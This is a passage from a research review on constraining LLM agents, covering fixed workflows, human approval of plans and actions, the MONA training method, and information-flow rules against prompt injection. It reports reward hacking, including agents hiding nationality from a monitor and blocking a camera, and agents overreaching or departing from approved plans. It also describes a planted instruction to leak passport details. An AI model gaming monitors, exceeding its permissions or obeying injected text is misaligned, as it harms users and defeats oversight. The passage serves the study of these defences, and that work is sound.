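|---|---|---|---|
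| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

The first harness made Gemma's runs on the loans significantly more repeatable, but it made both models' runs on the contract significantly less so, even though the agents had less freedom than before. Dhage traced this to the plan that each agent wrote in its own words before starting. The tools, their order and the final outputs were already nearly identical from run to run, so whether two records matched depended mostly on wording, such as "load_document" in one plan and "Load Document" in another. Dhage attributes the reversals to chance differences in which phrasing was most common, though the first harness may also have influenced how the models phrased their plans.

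The second harness required the agent to write its plan as a list of steps and tools in a set format, called a schema. The harness compared the list with the permitted sequence and made the agent write a new one if they didn't match. Three of the four combinations then reached 1.000, and the fourth reached 0.980 because Qwen failed to call a required tool in two runs. The paper's abstract, however, gives 1.000 for all four.

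Part of this improvement arose because the harness recorded the standard version of any plan that passed the check, so differences in wording could no longer count. The check also accepted only one sequence of steps. It would be much harder to get the same plan a hundred times from an agent that had to work it out for itself.

The tasks were too easy to reveal much about lost usefulness. The agents succeeded in at least 97% of runs without a harness and in 98% to 100% with the plan check. Compared with no harness, Qwen finished 14% to 25% sooner with the plan check, while Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, probably because more of its plans failed the check and it had to rewrite them.

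### Workflows written by people and by models

A fixed procedure can also beat a free agent on harder tasks. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote workflows by hand for 19 kinds of task and compared them with an agent that had the same model and tools but chose its own steps. The workflows scored 0.64 on average, against 0.56 for the free agent, and cost less than half as much. They won on 12 tasks, with the largest leads on financial questions (0.75 against 0.32) and tax rules (0.50 against 0.15). The free agent won on the other seven, including retail customer service, where it led narrowly (0.56 against 0.52).

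The workflows also contained more knowledge. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them, while the free agent had a default prompt with none of what they had learned. The comparison therefore shows that a good procedure is worth having, but not that an agent does better when forced to follow one. A fairer test, like Schabert and Peters's, would give the free agent the same procedure as advice.

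Both did poorly on trip planning, where the workflow scored 0.21 and the free agent 0.16. Kumar and colleagues had a strong coding model study example problems and write its own workflows. One of these solved 97% of the trips, using an ordinary search program with no language model. The researchers describe such programs as a kind of "reward hacking" because they bypass the tools they were supposed to use, but most of them also worked on new examples.

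This program is far more predictable and far more successful than the free agent, which counts against the middle version of the inseparability claim. But it works because every request has the same form. The coding model did the open-ended work of finding a method before the test began. If the parents also ask for a hotel with a lift, somebody may have to write a new program.

### Does the loss grow as models improve?

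In 2024, a fixed procedure was the best openly available way to fix software bugs with a language model. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that models of the time were easily confused when they chose their own actions. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, and an early mistake could mislead it for the rest of the run. Their system, also called Agentless, always narrowed the bug's location from files to functions to lines, then had the model write several possible repairs, then ran tests to choose between them. It fixed 96 of 300 bugs, more than any open-source agent, for about 70 cents each. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* also found it the best open-source system for GPT-4o, which used it to solve 33.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

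Agents that could use tools freely soon overtook Agentless's fixed procedure. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, o3-mini solved 39% of the bugs with Agentless and 61% when it could use tools freely, although the two versions of the model differed slightly. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the percentage of bugs that six models solved with each method.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Free agent | Lost with the workflow |
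|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4 | 34.4 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 54.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2 | 72.7 | 22.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 19.5 |

The three models that scored highest with the workflow lost at least 14 points by using it, while two of the other three lost little or nothing. This fits the earlier argument that constraints help weak agents more than strong ones. However, the losses are probably larger than fixing the order alone would cause, because the workflow in this comparison produced a single repair without running tests, whereas the free agents had a command line. The free-agent scores for the two Claude models also come from Anthropic's own tests.

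Training matters as well as general ability. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model that learned to fix bugs within a fixed workflow and solved 60.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified that way. After further training on 5,000 agent trajectories, the model solved 48.6% as a free agent. By September 2026, free agents with only a command line had reached 97% on the same test (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). None of these comparisons includes a model that strong in a fixed workflow, so we can't tell how much a fixed workflow would lose now.

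Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, studied longer and more open-ended work. Their agents entered machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours to build a program that makes good predictions, and could win medals by matching the better human entrants. One agent worked in a single session and decided for itself how to use the time. The others were published systems in which an outer program organised the search, for example by choosing which earlier attempt to improve next. All had the same model, hardware and time limit.

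With GLM 5.2, the free agent won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published structured system. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the structured systems did better than the free agent on average, though the difference in medals could be due to chance. The free agent usually built one complete program and kept changing parts of it, which let it reuse its code and saved results. However, the structured systems fix only how the search proceeds, and most let the model choose its own actions within each attempt. The result is therefore evidence about a looser procedure than the one Schabert and Peters used.

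On data-analysis questions, *FDABench* (2025) found that a workflow built around planning was the cheapest but did much worse on hard tasks, while teams of agents still did well on them.

The evidence from business procedures is weaker. In Schabert and Peters' study, step-by-step delivery helped the smallest model but lowered the raw accuracy of the three larger ones. Among those three, the loss didn't rise steadily with ability, since GLM 5 lost more than Kimi, the strongest model.

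### Fixing only part of the procedure

A developer can also fix the few parts of a procedure that matter and leave the rest open. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this on simulated purchasing projects. Some steps had to wait for others, and the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and requested others again. The agent had to carry out every permitted step exactly once.

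The researchers varied how strongly the state of the project controlled the agent. Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without an error when it saw only the conversation, and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. With a direct instruction at each turn, such as a notice that a step was blocked, it completed 84%. With a gate that also rejected forbidden steps, it completed 98%. In one example, the model repeated a step even though the checklist showed it as done.

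A smaller model did worse than the larger one without the gate, but about equally well with it. When the larger model could reason before each turn, instructing it and stopping it no longer produced significantly different results. So the gate became less necessary as models improved, but it didn't start to hinder them, because, like masking illegal moves in chess, it blocked only steps that would have been mistakes.

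This depends on the gate being right. In another test, the agent had to recognise from ordinary conversation when a task was due. When a gate enforced its own judgement of this, a 35-billion-parameter model did worse than with the conversation alone. The Lisbon agent's harness could safely require the agent to check the total before paying, because a program can verify that. It would do better to leave the number of searches and the choice between Thursday and Friday to the agent.

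## What does it cost to have a person approve what an agent does?

A program can check the total before the Lisbon agent pays, but it can't tell whether the parents would hate a 6 a.m. flight. Developers often leave such judgements to a person, who can make them before the work starts, during it, or in general rules written beforehand.

| Form of approval | What becomes predictable | What it demands of the person |
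|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The outline of the run, if the agent keeps to the plan | Reading and judging the whole plan once |
| Approving each action | Each action, moments before it happens | A decision at every step |
| Writing permissions beforehand | That forbidden kinds of action won't happen | Deciding about whole categories before seeing any cases |

### Do people improve an agent's plans?

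*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, paying off a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Three of the agent's original plans earned a 5, and the other three had flaws.

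On average, people made all three of the perfect plans worse. Among people who could edit the plan but not the actions, the alarm plan's rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3, and success on that task was 75%, compared with 95% when the agent worked alone. Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans, which put two currency trades in a single step. Without editing, the agent made only one of the trades, so it always failed. With editing, it succeeded 10% to 13% of the time.

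Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time alone, 47% when people could only edit the plan, and 56% when they could both edit the plan and approve the actions. These differences could be due to chance. Approving actions did help with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% when the agent worked alone to 23% when people could correct its actions.

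Most participants didn't notice the flaws. Among people who saw the three flawed plans but couldn't edit them, 79% to 97% trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Their trust was sometimes reasonable, since the flawed credit-card plan still worked 78% of the time when the agent followed it alone. Taking part in the planning also increased people's mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

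The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so we can't infer much about current agents from its success rates. But the damage to good plans may still matter, because as agents write better plans, approvers have fewer mistakes to fix and just as many chances to introduce new ones.

A person can contribute more when they know something the agent doesn't. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested a web-browsing agent that shows the user its plan and waits for them to accept it. Language models played the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant skills. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 42.6% with a stronger model as the user, and 51.9% when the user was the same model as the agent but had a human-written solution plan for each question.

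These simulated users did much more than approve plans. They also helped the agent when it got stuck, and answered the question themselves if the agent didn't. The user with the solution plans answered 18% of questions this way. The experiment therefore shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, but not how much of the gain came from discussing the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system. Seven of them edited plans to add their own preferences, which even a very capable agent might not have guessed. Three were disappointed because the agent didn't take their changes into account.

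An approved plan makes a run predictable only if the agent follows it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent had departed from a plan the user had approved or expected. A harness can enforce a plan that names the exact tools, as Dhage's did. But Magentic-UI's plans are ordinary sentences, and "find a central hotel" could describe hundreds of different trajectories.

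### Approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic worries about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents.

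A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of all commands. A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. A research company did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

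The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people and doesn't show that the same people got tired. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

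If the Lisbon agent has to ask before every payment, the harness can guarantee that the agent never pays without the customer's consent. But the customer may still regret a payment if they approve it without reading the prompt.

Anthropic's automatic check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but Anthropic says Claude can usually find another way to do the task when this happens. Anthropic warned that the check was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully reviewed every action. Probably only a minority of people did so.

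Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many people seem to stop approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Part of the change may be because manual approval was the default, and some users would have preferred more independence from the start.

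This style of supervision is less tiring, but it gives up the guarantee that nothing happens without consent. If the Lisbon agent makes a non-refundable booking, the customer can't undo it by interrupting afterwards.

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to limit the damage an agent can do. A sandbox lets the agent work freely with certain files and websites, and the user sees a prompt only when it tries to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84% in internal tests. With fewer prompts, users might read each one more carefully. The limits also hold no matter how tired the user is. But somebody has to set them up, and each new kind of work may need new permissions.

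### Rules written beforehand

A user could also decide in advance what an agent may do. The Lisbon customer might let it search, forbid it to read their messages, and require it to ask before it spends money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry.

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions. The assistant's tasks required eleven of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had allowed eight actions in advance, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote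 rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Result | Approved every action | Model allowed some | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
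| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group helped by a model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules saved each person about seven prompts compared with reviewing every action, but it did not reliably save time.

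No group lost much useful work. People who approved every action let through 94.1% of the required actions, and the group helped by a model let through 96.9%. Completion was also high with written rules, where "never" blocked only 11 of 385 required actions.

The rules gave little protection because participants seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

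This hesitation is understandable for spending, where a "never" rule would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking any useful work, and only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They didn't know what the assistant would try, so it may have seemed sensible not to rule out access in advance.

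It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much. Their approval rate was higher partly because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts about it. But this can't explain why less overreach was blocked overall, because that figure includes everything their "never" rules stopped.

Yan's definition of overreach also includes actions that people may have wanted. Calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach because nobody had requested it, yet 88% of the people who reviewed every action allowed it. Posting publicly that the user was travelling is more worrying, and 15 of the 31 rule-writers who saw that prompt approved it. The day was simulated, so participants did not risk their own money or privacy. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them.

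People can also write rules that allow too much. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Such rules save attention, but the agent is no more predictable than it would be with no rules.

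### When should an agent ask?

In the reports that Mittal and colleagues collected, users complained more often about agents asking too little than about agents asking too much. In 4.2% of the reports, an agent had done something consequential or hard to reverse without asking. In 1.2%, it had asked for permission or information it didn't need. These are shares of the 6,623 reported failures, so they don't measure how often either problem happens when people use agents.

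They may not even show which problem is more common. People rarely post about one unnecessary question, but they might well post about a deleted database. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users, the types those users had met most often weren't the ones that appeared most often on Reddit. The users rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered acting without permission more serious and harder to notice.

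A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the user should refuse an action, h the harm if it goes ahead, a the probability that the user notices the problem, and c the cost of the interruption. Ignoring good actions that the user refuses by mistake, asking is worthwhile when

p × a × h > c.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hotel booking is wrong, a wrong booking costs 400 dollars, and an interruption costs the customer 50 cents' worth of attention. If the customer notices 90% of mistakes, asking for approval is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 400 = 3.60 dollars. If they notice 5%, like the testers who had already seen many prompts, asking is worth 20 cents, less than the interruption costs. Each needless question may also make the customer less likely to notice mistakes in later ones, so an agent can make its approver more useful by asking less often.

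Magentic-UI is meant to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Its developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling, and a language model decides whether it should ask before clicking a particular button. Even so, six of the 12 people in the study thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, though several wanted to approve payments.

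### Approval during training

Approval can also influence what an agent learns. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may earn rewards in a way its designers didn't want, which is called reward hacking. Hacks are particularly hard to detect when they take several steps that each look harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent such hacks.

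In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action if the rewards for that action and everything after it add up to a high total. The agent can therefore learn a strange first step because of a reward it receives much later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA ignores those later rewards and uses an overseer's judgement instead. For an action a in situation s, the reward is

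r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer scores how useful the action seems for what comes next, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training algorithm adds this score to the immediate reward and makes the action more or less likely in future.
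4. The agent takes its next action, whose reward doesn't change how the algorithm treats the previous one.

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or a written scoring rule.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small test environments, using the same rewards for both.

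| Task | Possible reward hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are correct but too easy | High measured scores, poor programs | Lower measured scores, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Higher scores than should be possible without the nationality | About the best possible score without the nationality |
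| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in both boxes | Learned the hack | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which the monitor didn't detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

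The camera task shows why looking only one step ahead helps. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the honest solution takes 5 steps, it earns 0.95. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 12 steps, it earns 1.88, so ordinary training rewards the hack more. But moving a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of it.

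The overseer's judgement can be imperfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added large errors to the scores in the camera task, they could still get good results without the hack by having the training count rewards from somewhat further ahead. But the judgement has to be independent of the results. In one version of the loan task, they scored each summary by how well a fixed model made the decision from it, and the agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary.

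MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will never carry out a longer hack, since it only removes the training reward for doing so. It makes an agent's strategies easier to anticipate, but it doesn't create an invariant. The experiments were also very small, and the two that used language models had only two steps each, far fewer than most agents take in practice.

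### Plans the approver can't understand

An approver who must understand a plan before approving it will reject some good ones. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a mistake and recognised as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned this move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it. If Vinge's Principle is right, more capable agents will more often propose good plans that their approvers don't understand, so requiring approval will block more good plans.

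One reply is that checking can be much easier than inventing. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. The Lisbon customer might never have thought of flying to Porto and taking a train, but they can easily check the price and the arrival time. An agent trained on a person's approval can therefore become better than that person, because it can try many actions and learn the ones that people recognise as good, rather than learning only what people would do.

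The reply doesn't work for AlphaGo's move, because no short calculation could have shown the experts that it was good. They would have had to see how the game developed, and MONA's overseer isn't allowed to use that information. The agent could explain its reasoning before the overseer gives a score, but this also rewards it for being persuasive. An overseer could spend more effort on each judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets and even whole research projects for this. These may be practical during training, but they take too long for someone waiting to book a hotel.

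Even easy checks help only if people make them. Most participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans for everyday tasks, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Approvers may accept bad plans they could have understood more often than they reject good plans they couldn't understand.

Whether a customer should reject plans they can't understand depends on how much harm the bad ones would do. Suppose an agent proposes ten such plans. Seven would each save 50 dollars, and three would each lose 500. Rejecting them all gives up 350 dollars in savings but avoids 1,500 in losses. If each bad plan lost only 50 dollars, the customer would do better to accept all ten.

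In Go, the worst a strange move can do is lose the game, and the rules define winning exactly. Designers can therefore train the program on the results of its games, and requiring approval would only make it a weaker player. Approval, like quantilizing, is more useful when the measure of success leaves something out. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for such cases, but only for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, which they thought could do too little harm to justify the loss in performance.

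## How much task success do enforced rules cost?

A tired approver may let through a payment that a harness would block every time. But a harness applies its rule even when the rule is wrong, so it may also block payments the customer wanted.

Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from research on prompt injection, in which a stranger plants an instruction in an email or web page that an agent reads. For example, a hotel review might include an instruction for the Lisbon agent to email the parents' passport details to a certain address. The model receives both the review and the customer's request as text, and it sometimes follows the planted instruction. Security researchers therefore put rules in the harness that still hold when this happens. They also measure how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, often using AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking,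 travel, workplace messaging (Slack), and email and calendar work.

### Labels that follow the data

Many of these rules rely on information-flow control, which keeps track of where data came from and who may see it. It has three steps:

1. The harness labels each piece of data as it arrives. One label records whether the data is trusted, like the customer's request, or untrusted, like a web page that an outsider could have altered. Another lists the people who may read it.
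2. When the agent produces something new, the harness combines the labels of everything that went into it. The result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people on every input's list may read it.
3. Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with the rule for that tool. If the call breaks the rule, the harness refuses it or asks a person.

Suppose the customer and the parents may read the passport file, while the parents and the hotel may read the booking. Only the parents may read both documents, so a message based on both may go only to them.

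*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if its context is trusted, meaning no untrusted text has entered it. It may send data if its context is trusted or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

The harness can't detect which words influenced the model, so it treats all of them as if they did. Once the Lisbon agent reads one hotel review, its context is untrusted, and the harness blocks it from paying for a flight even if the flight has nothing to do with the review.

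Some of this caution is unavoidable. Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce secrecy exactly, so information-flow control uses a stricter rule that depends only on what the agent has read and who will receive the message. This rule also blocks some messages that would have revealed nothing.

Labels also get stricter as a run goes on, which researchers call label creep. If one source in ten is untrusted, an agent that reads 20 sources at random has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finishing with a trusted context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated several agents that shared tasks but had separate contexts. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them slowed the spread of restrictive labels. But even an ideal arrangement couldn't stop it, so they conclude that systems also need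 ways to relax labels. Their simulation had no language models and counted restricted tool calls instead of failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much task success real agents would lose.

### One endorsement instead of ten approvals

A harness can slow label creep by hiding untrusted text from the agent. FIDES, an earlier system by many of the same researchers as Kolluri and colleagues, replaces the text with a placeholder called a variable, so the agent's own context stays trusted. The agent can pass the variable to a tool, for example to forward an email it has never read. It can also ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract a fact from the email into another variable.

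Hiding the text doesn't work when the agent needs to read it to know what to do next. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete an emailed to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Opening the email makes the agent's context untrusted, so the harness requires a separate approval for each action.

Their own agent, Prudentia, can instead ask the user to endorse the email when the agent opens it. If the user agrees, the harness relabels the email as trusted, and Prudentia completes all ten items without asking again.

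The single decision carries more risk than any of the ten. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list and the user overlooks it, the agent will carry it out. With separate approvals, the user would at least have seen a request for it. But people often approve dangerous requests without noticing the danger, especially after many prompts, so one careful look at the email might protect the user better than separate approvals.

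Some tasks can also be completed without endorsement. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email and finished the task without interrupting the user, because it didn't plan any consequential actions after reading them.

### How many approvals does a task need?

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that break the rules and therefore need a person's approval. The approval load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes. The completion rate with at most k approvals is

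TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / (number of tasks).

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight: five without approval, two with one approval each, and one with four. Its approval load is 2 + 4 = 6. Its completion rate is 50% with no approvals, 70% with at most one, and 80% with at most four.

Earlier studies reported that information-flow control reduced task completion by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that these studies unfairly compared agents that could never ask for approval (TCR@0) with unprotected agents that had no limit on approvals (TCR@∞). They say that products such as coding assistants ask before most consequential actions, and that an agent that had to ask but never got an answer could do little more than look things up.

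The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each of four agents completed, averaged over five repetitions. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action, while the others need it only for actions that break the rules.

| Agent | o3-mini, no approvals | o3-mini, unlimited | GPT-5, no approvals | GPT-5, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3 | 62.5 | 35.1 | 72.3 |
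| With rules | 35.5 | 62.5 | 43.4 | 72.3 |
| With rules and hidden variables (FIDES) | 50.1 | 64.3 | 57.1 | 78.9 |
| Plans around the rules (Prudentia) | 59.1 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 80.0 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the agent the rule for each tool and telling it whether its context is trusted. Before opening a variable, the agent has to explain why it needs the contents and what it will do next. Compared with FIDES, this planning raised task completion without approvals by 9 points with o3-mini and by almost 16 points with GPT-5. With GPT-5, it also cut the approval load from 41.3 to 7.3.

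Whether the old comparison was unfair depends on what the user would otherwise do. For someone who would approve every action by hand, the rules are a clear gain because they leave fewer requests to answer. But many people let their agents run without asking for approval. For them, the right baseline for o3-mini is 62.5%, since in these tests, which contained no attacks, an unrestricted agent would succeed as often as one whose every request is approved. From that baseline, success falls by 27.0 points under the plain rules, 12.4 under FIDES and 3.4 under Prudentia. With GPT-5, Prudentia without approvals did as well as the unrestricted basic agent.

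Prudentia's planning may also help with things other than the rules, which would make the rules seem to reduce task success less than they do. Prudentia scored 10.7 points lower on o3-mini and 7.3 points lower on GPT-5 with no approvals than it did with unlimited approvals. These figures are estimates, because nobody ran the agents without an approver. The researchers assumed a person would approve every request, then counted the runs that had needed no approval. An agent that couldn't ask for approval might have found another way to finish the task.

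Planning around rules seems to require a capable model. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals as Prudentia and 50.3% as FIDES. Even with unlimited approvals, it completed only 61.4% as Prudentia, compared with 72.2% as the basic agent. Better models may therefore lose less to rules of this kind, because they are better at finding a permitted route. They wouldn't have this advantage in the fixed bug-fixing workflow, which leaves no other route to find.

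Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, an AgentDojo task cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the type of work, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the agent with plain rules. With o3-mini, Prudentia took about twice as many turns. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce these costs. Most of the extra text was the same from call to call, which makes it cheaper to process.

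The rules guard only against planted text. If the Lisbon agent misreads the request and pays for the wrong weekend, the harness will let the payment through if everything in the agent's context is trusted. A person asked to approve the payment might catch the mistake.

### Rules broader than the danger

Other researchers found larger losses in task success. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a harness that tracks types of action instead of labels on data. It forbids certain combinations within a session, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company, though the agent may do either alone. It also checks each action against the task the user declared and requires approval for high-impact actions.

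Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of a legitimate AgentDojo task and a planted attack, and repeated the whole test three times. In the strict setting, the harness blocked every action that needed approval. In the other, a simulated person approved these actions unless they had failed another check. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the agent completed the legitimate task. The losses are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

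| Work | No rules | Strict | With approvals | Loss, strict | Loss, with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 96.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 14.7 | 9.6 |
| Banking | 68.8 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Travel | 59.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Slack | 73.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| All pairs | | | | 13.9 | 8.6 |

These differences depend on how often legitimate work needs a combination of actions that the rules forbid, not on the number of rules. Travel and Slack each had three forbidden pairs of actions, but the strict setting lowered task success by 4.0 points in travel and 16.5 in Slack. A rule about types of action applies equally to a confidential contract and a lunch menu if both count as documents. If the Lisbon agent's harness forbids sending anything outside after reading the parents' files, the agent can't then tell the hotel when the parents will arrive.

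Muruaga's system lets users authorise a forbidden pair when they declare the task, but they have to foresee that the task will need it.

Deleting a troublesome rule can be dangerous. Muruaga separately tested whether the harness would stop 544 attempts to steal data. None succeeded with the full set of rules, but 39.9% did after Muruaga removed one forbidden pair. The test contained only attacks, so it didn't measure how much legitimate work the missing rule would have freed. Still, a nearly complete set of rules can let many attacks through, and adding rules to stop them may block more legitimate work.

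Enforcement can block harmless work when its components are configured inconsistently. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a harness on 54 ordinary operations, such as reading and changing files in a workspace. The harness wrongly refused six of them, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 22.2), because its rule checker and the operating system's sandbox had different lists of permitted locations. The rule checker allowed the agent to write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed only the current session's folder. The rule checker by itself refused none of the 54 operations.

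Jing first counted 11 wrongful refusals, then found that five resulted from an error in the model of the test sandbox, which had treated read-only operations as writes. The rule checker had a count of zero, but Jing counted an operation as going ahead when the checker asked for approval, so a user might still have had to answer some questions.

The loss in task success can differ from the rate of wrongly refused operations. It can be smaller, because an agent may find another way after a refusal, but it can also be larger when a task needs many operations. If the harness wrongly refused each operation with an independent probability of 11.1%, and the agent couldn't work around refusals, it would finish only about 31% of tasks that needed ten operations.

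### Plans the agent can't revise

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) enforces information-flow rules on an agent that writes a complete plan before using any tools. The harness works out the labels each step would have and checks the whole plan. If one consequential step depends on untrusted data, the harness rejects the plan and ends the task without giving the agent a second attempt, even if all the other steps are harmless.

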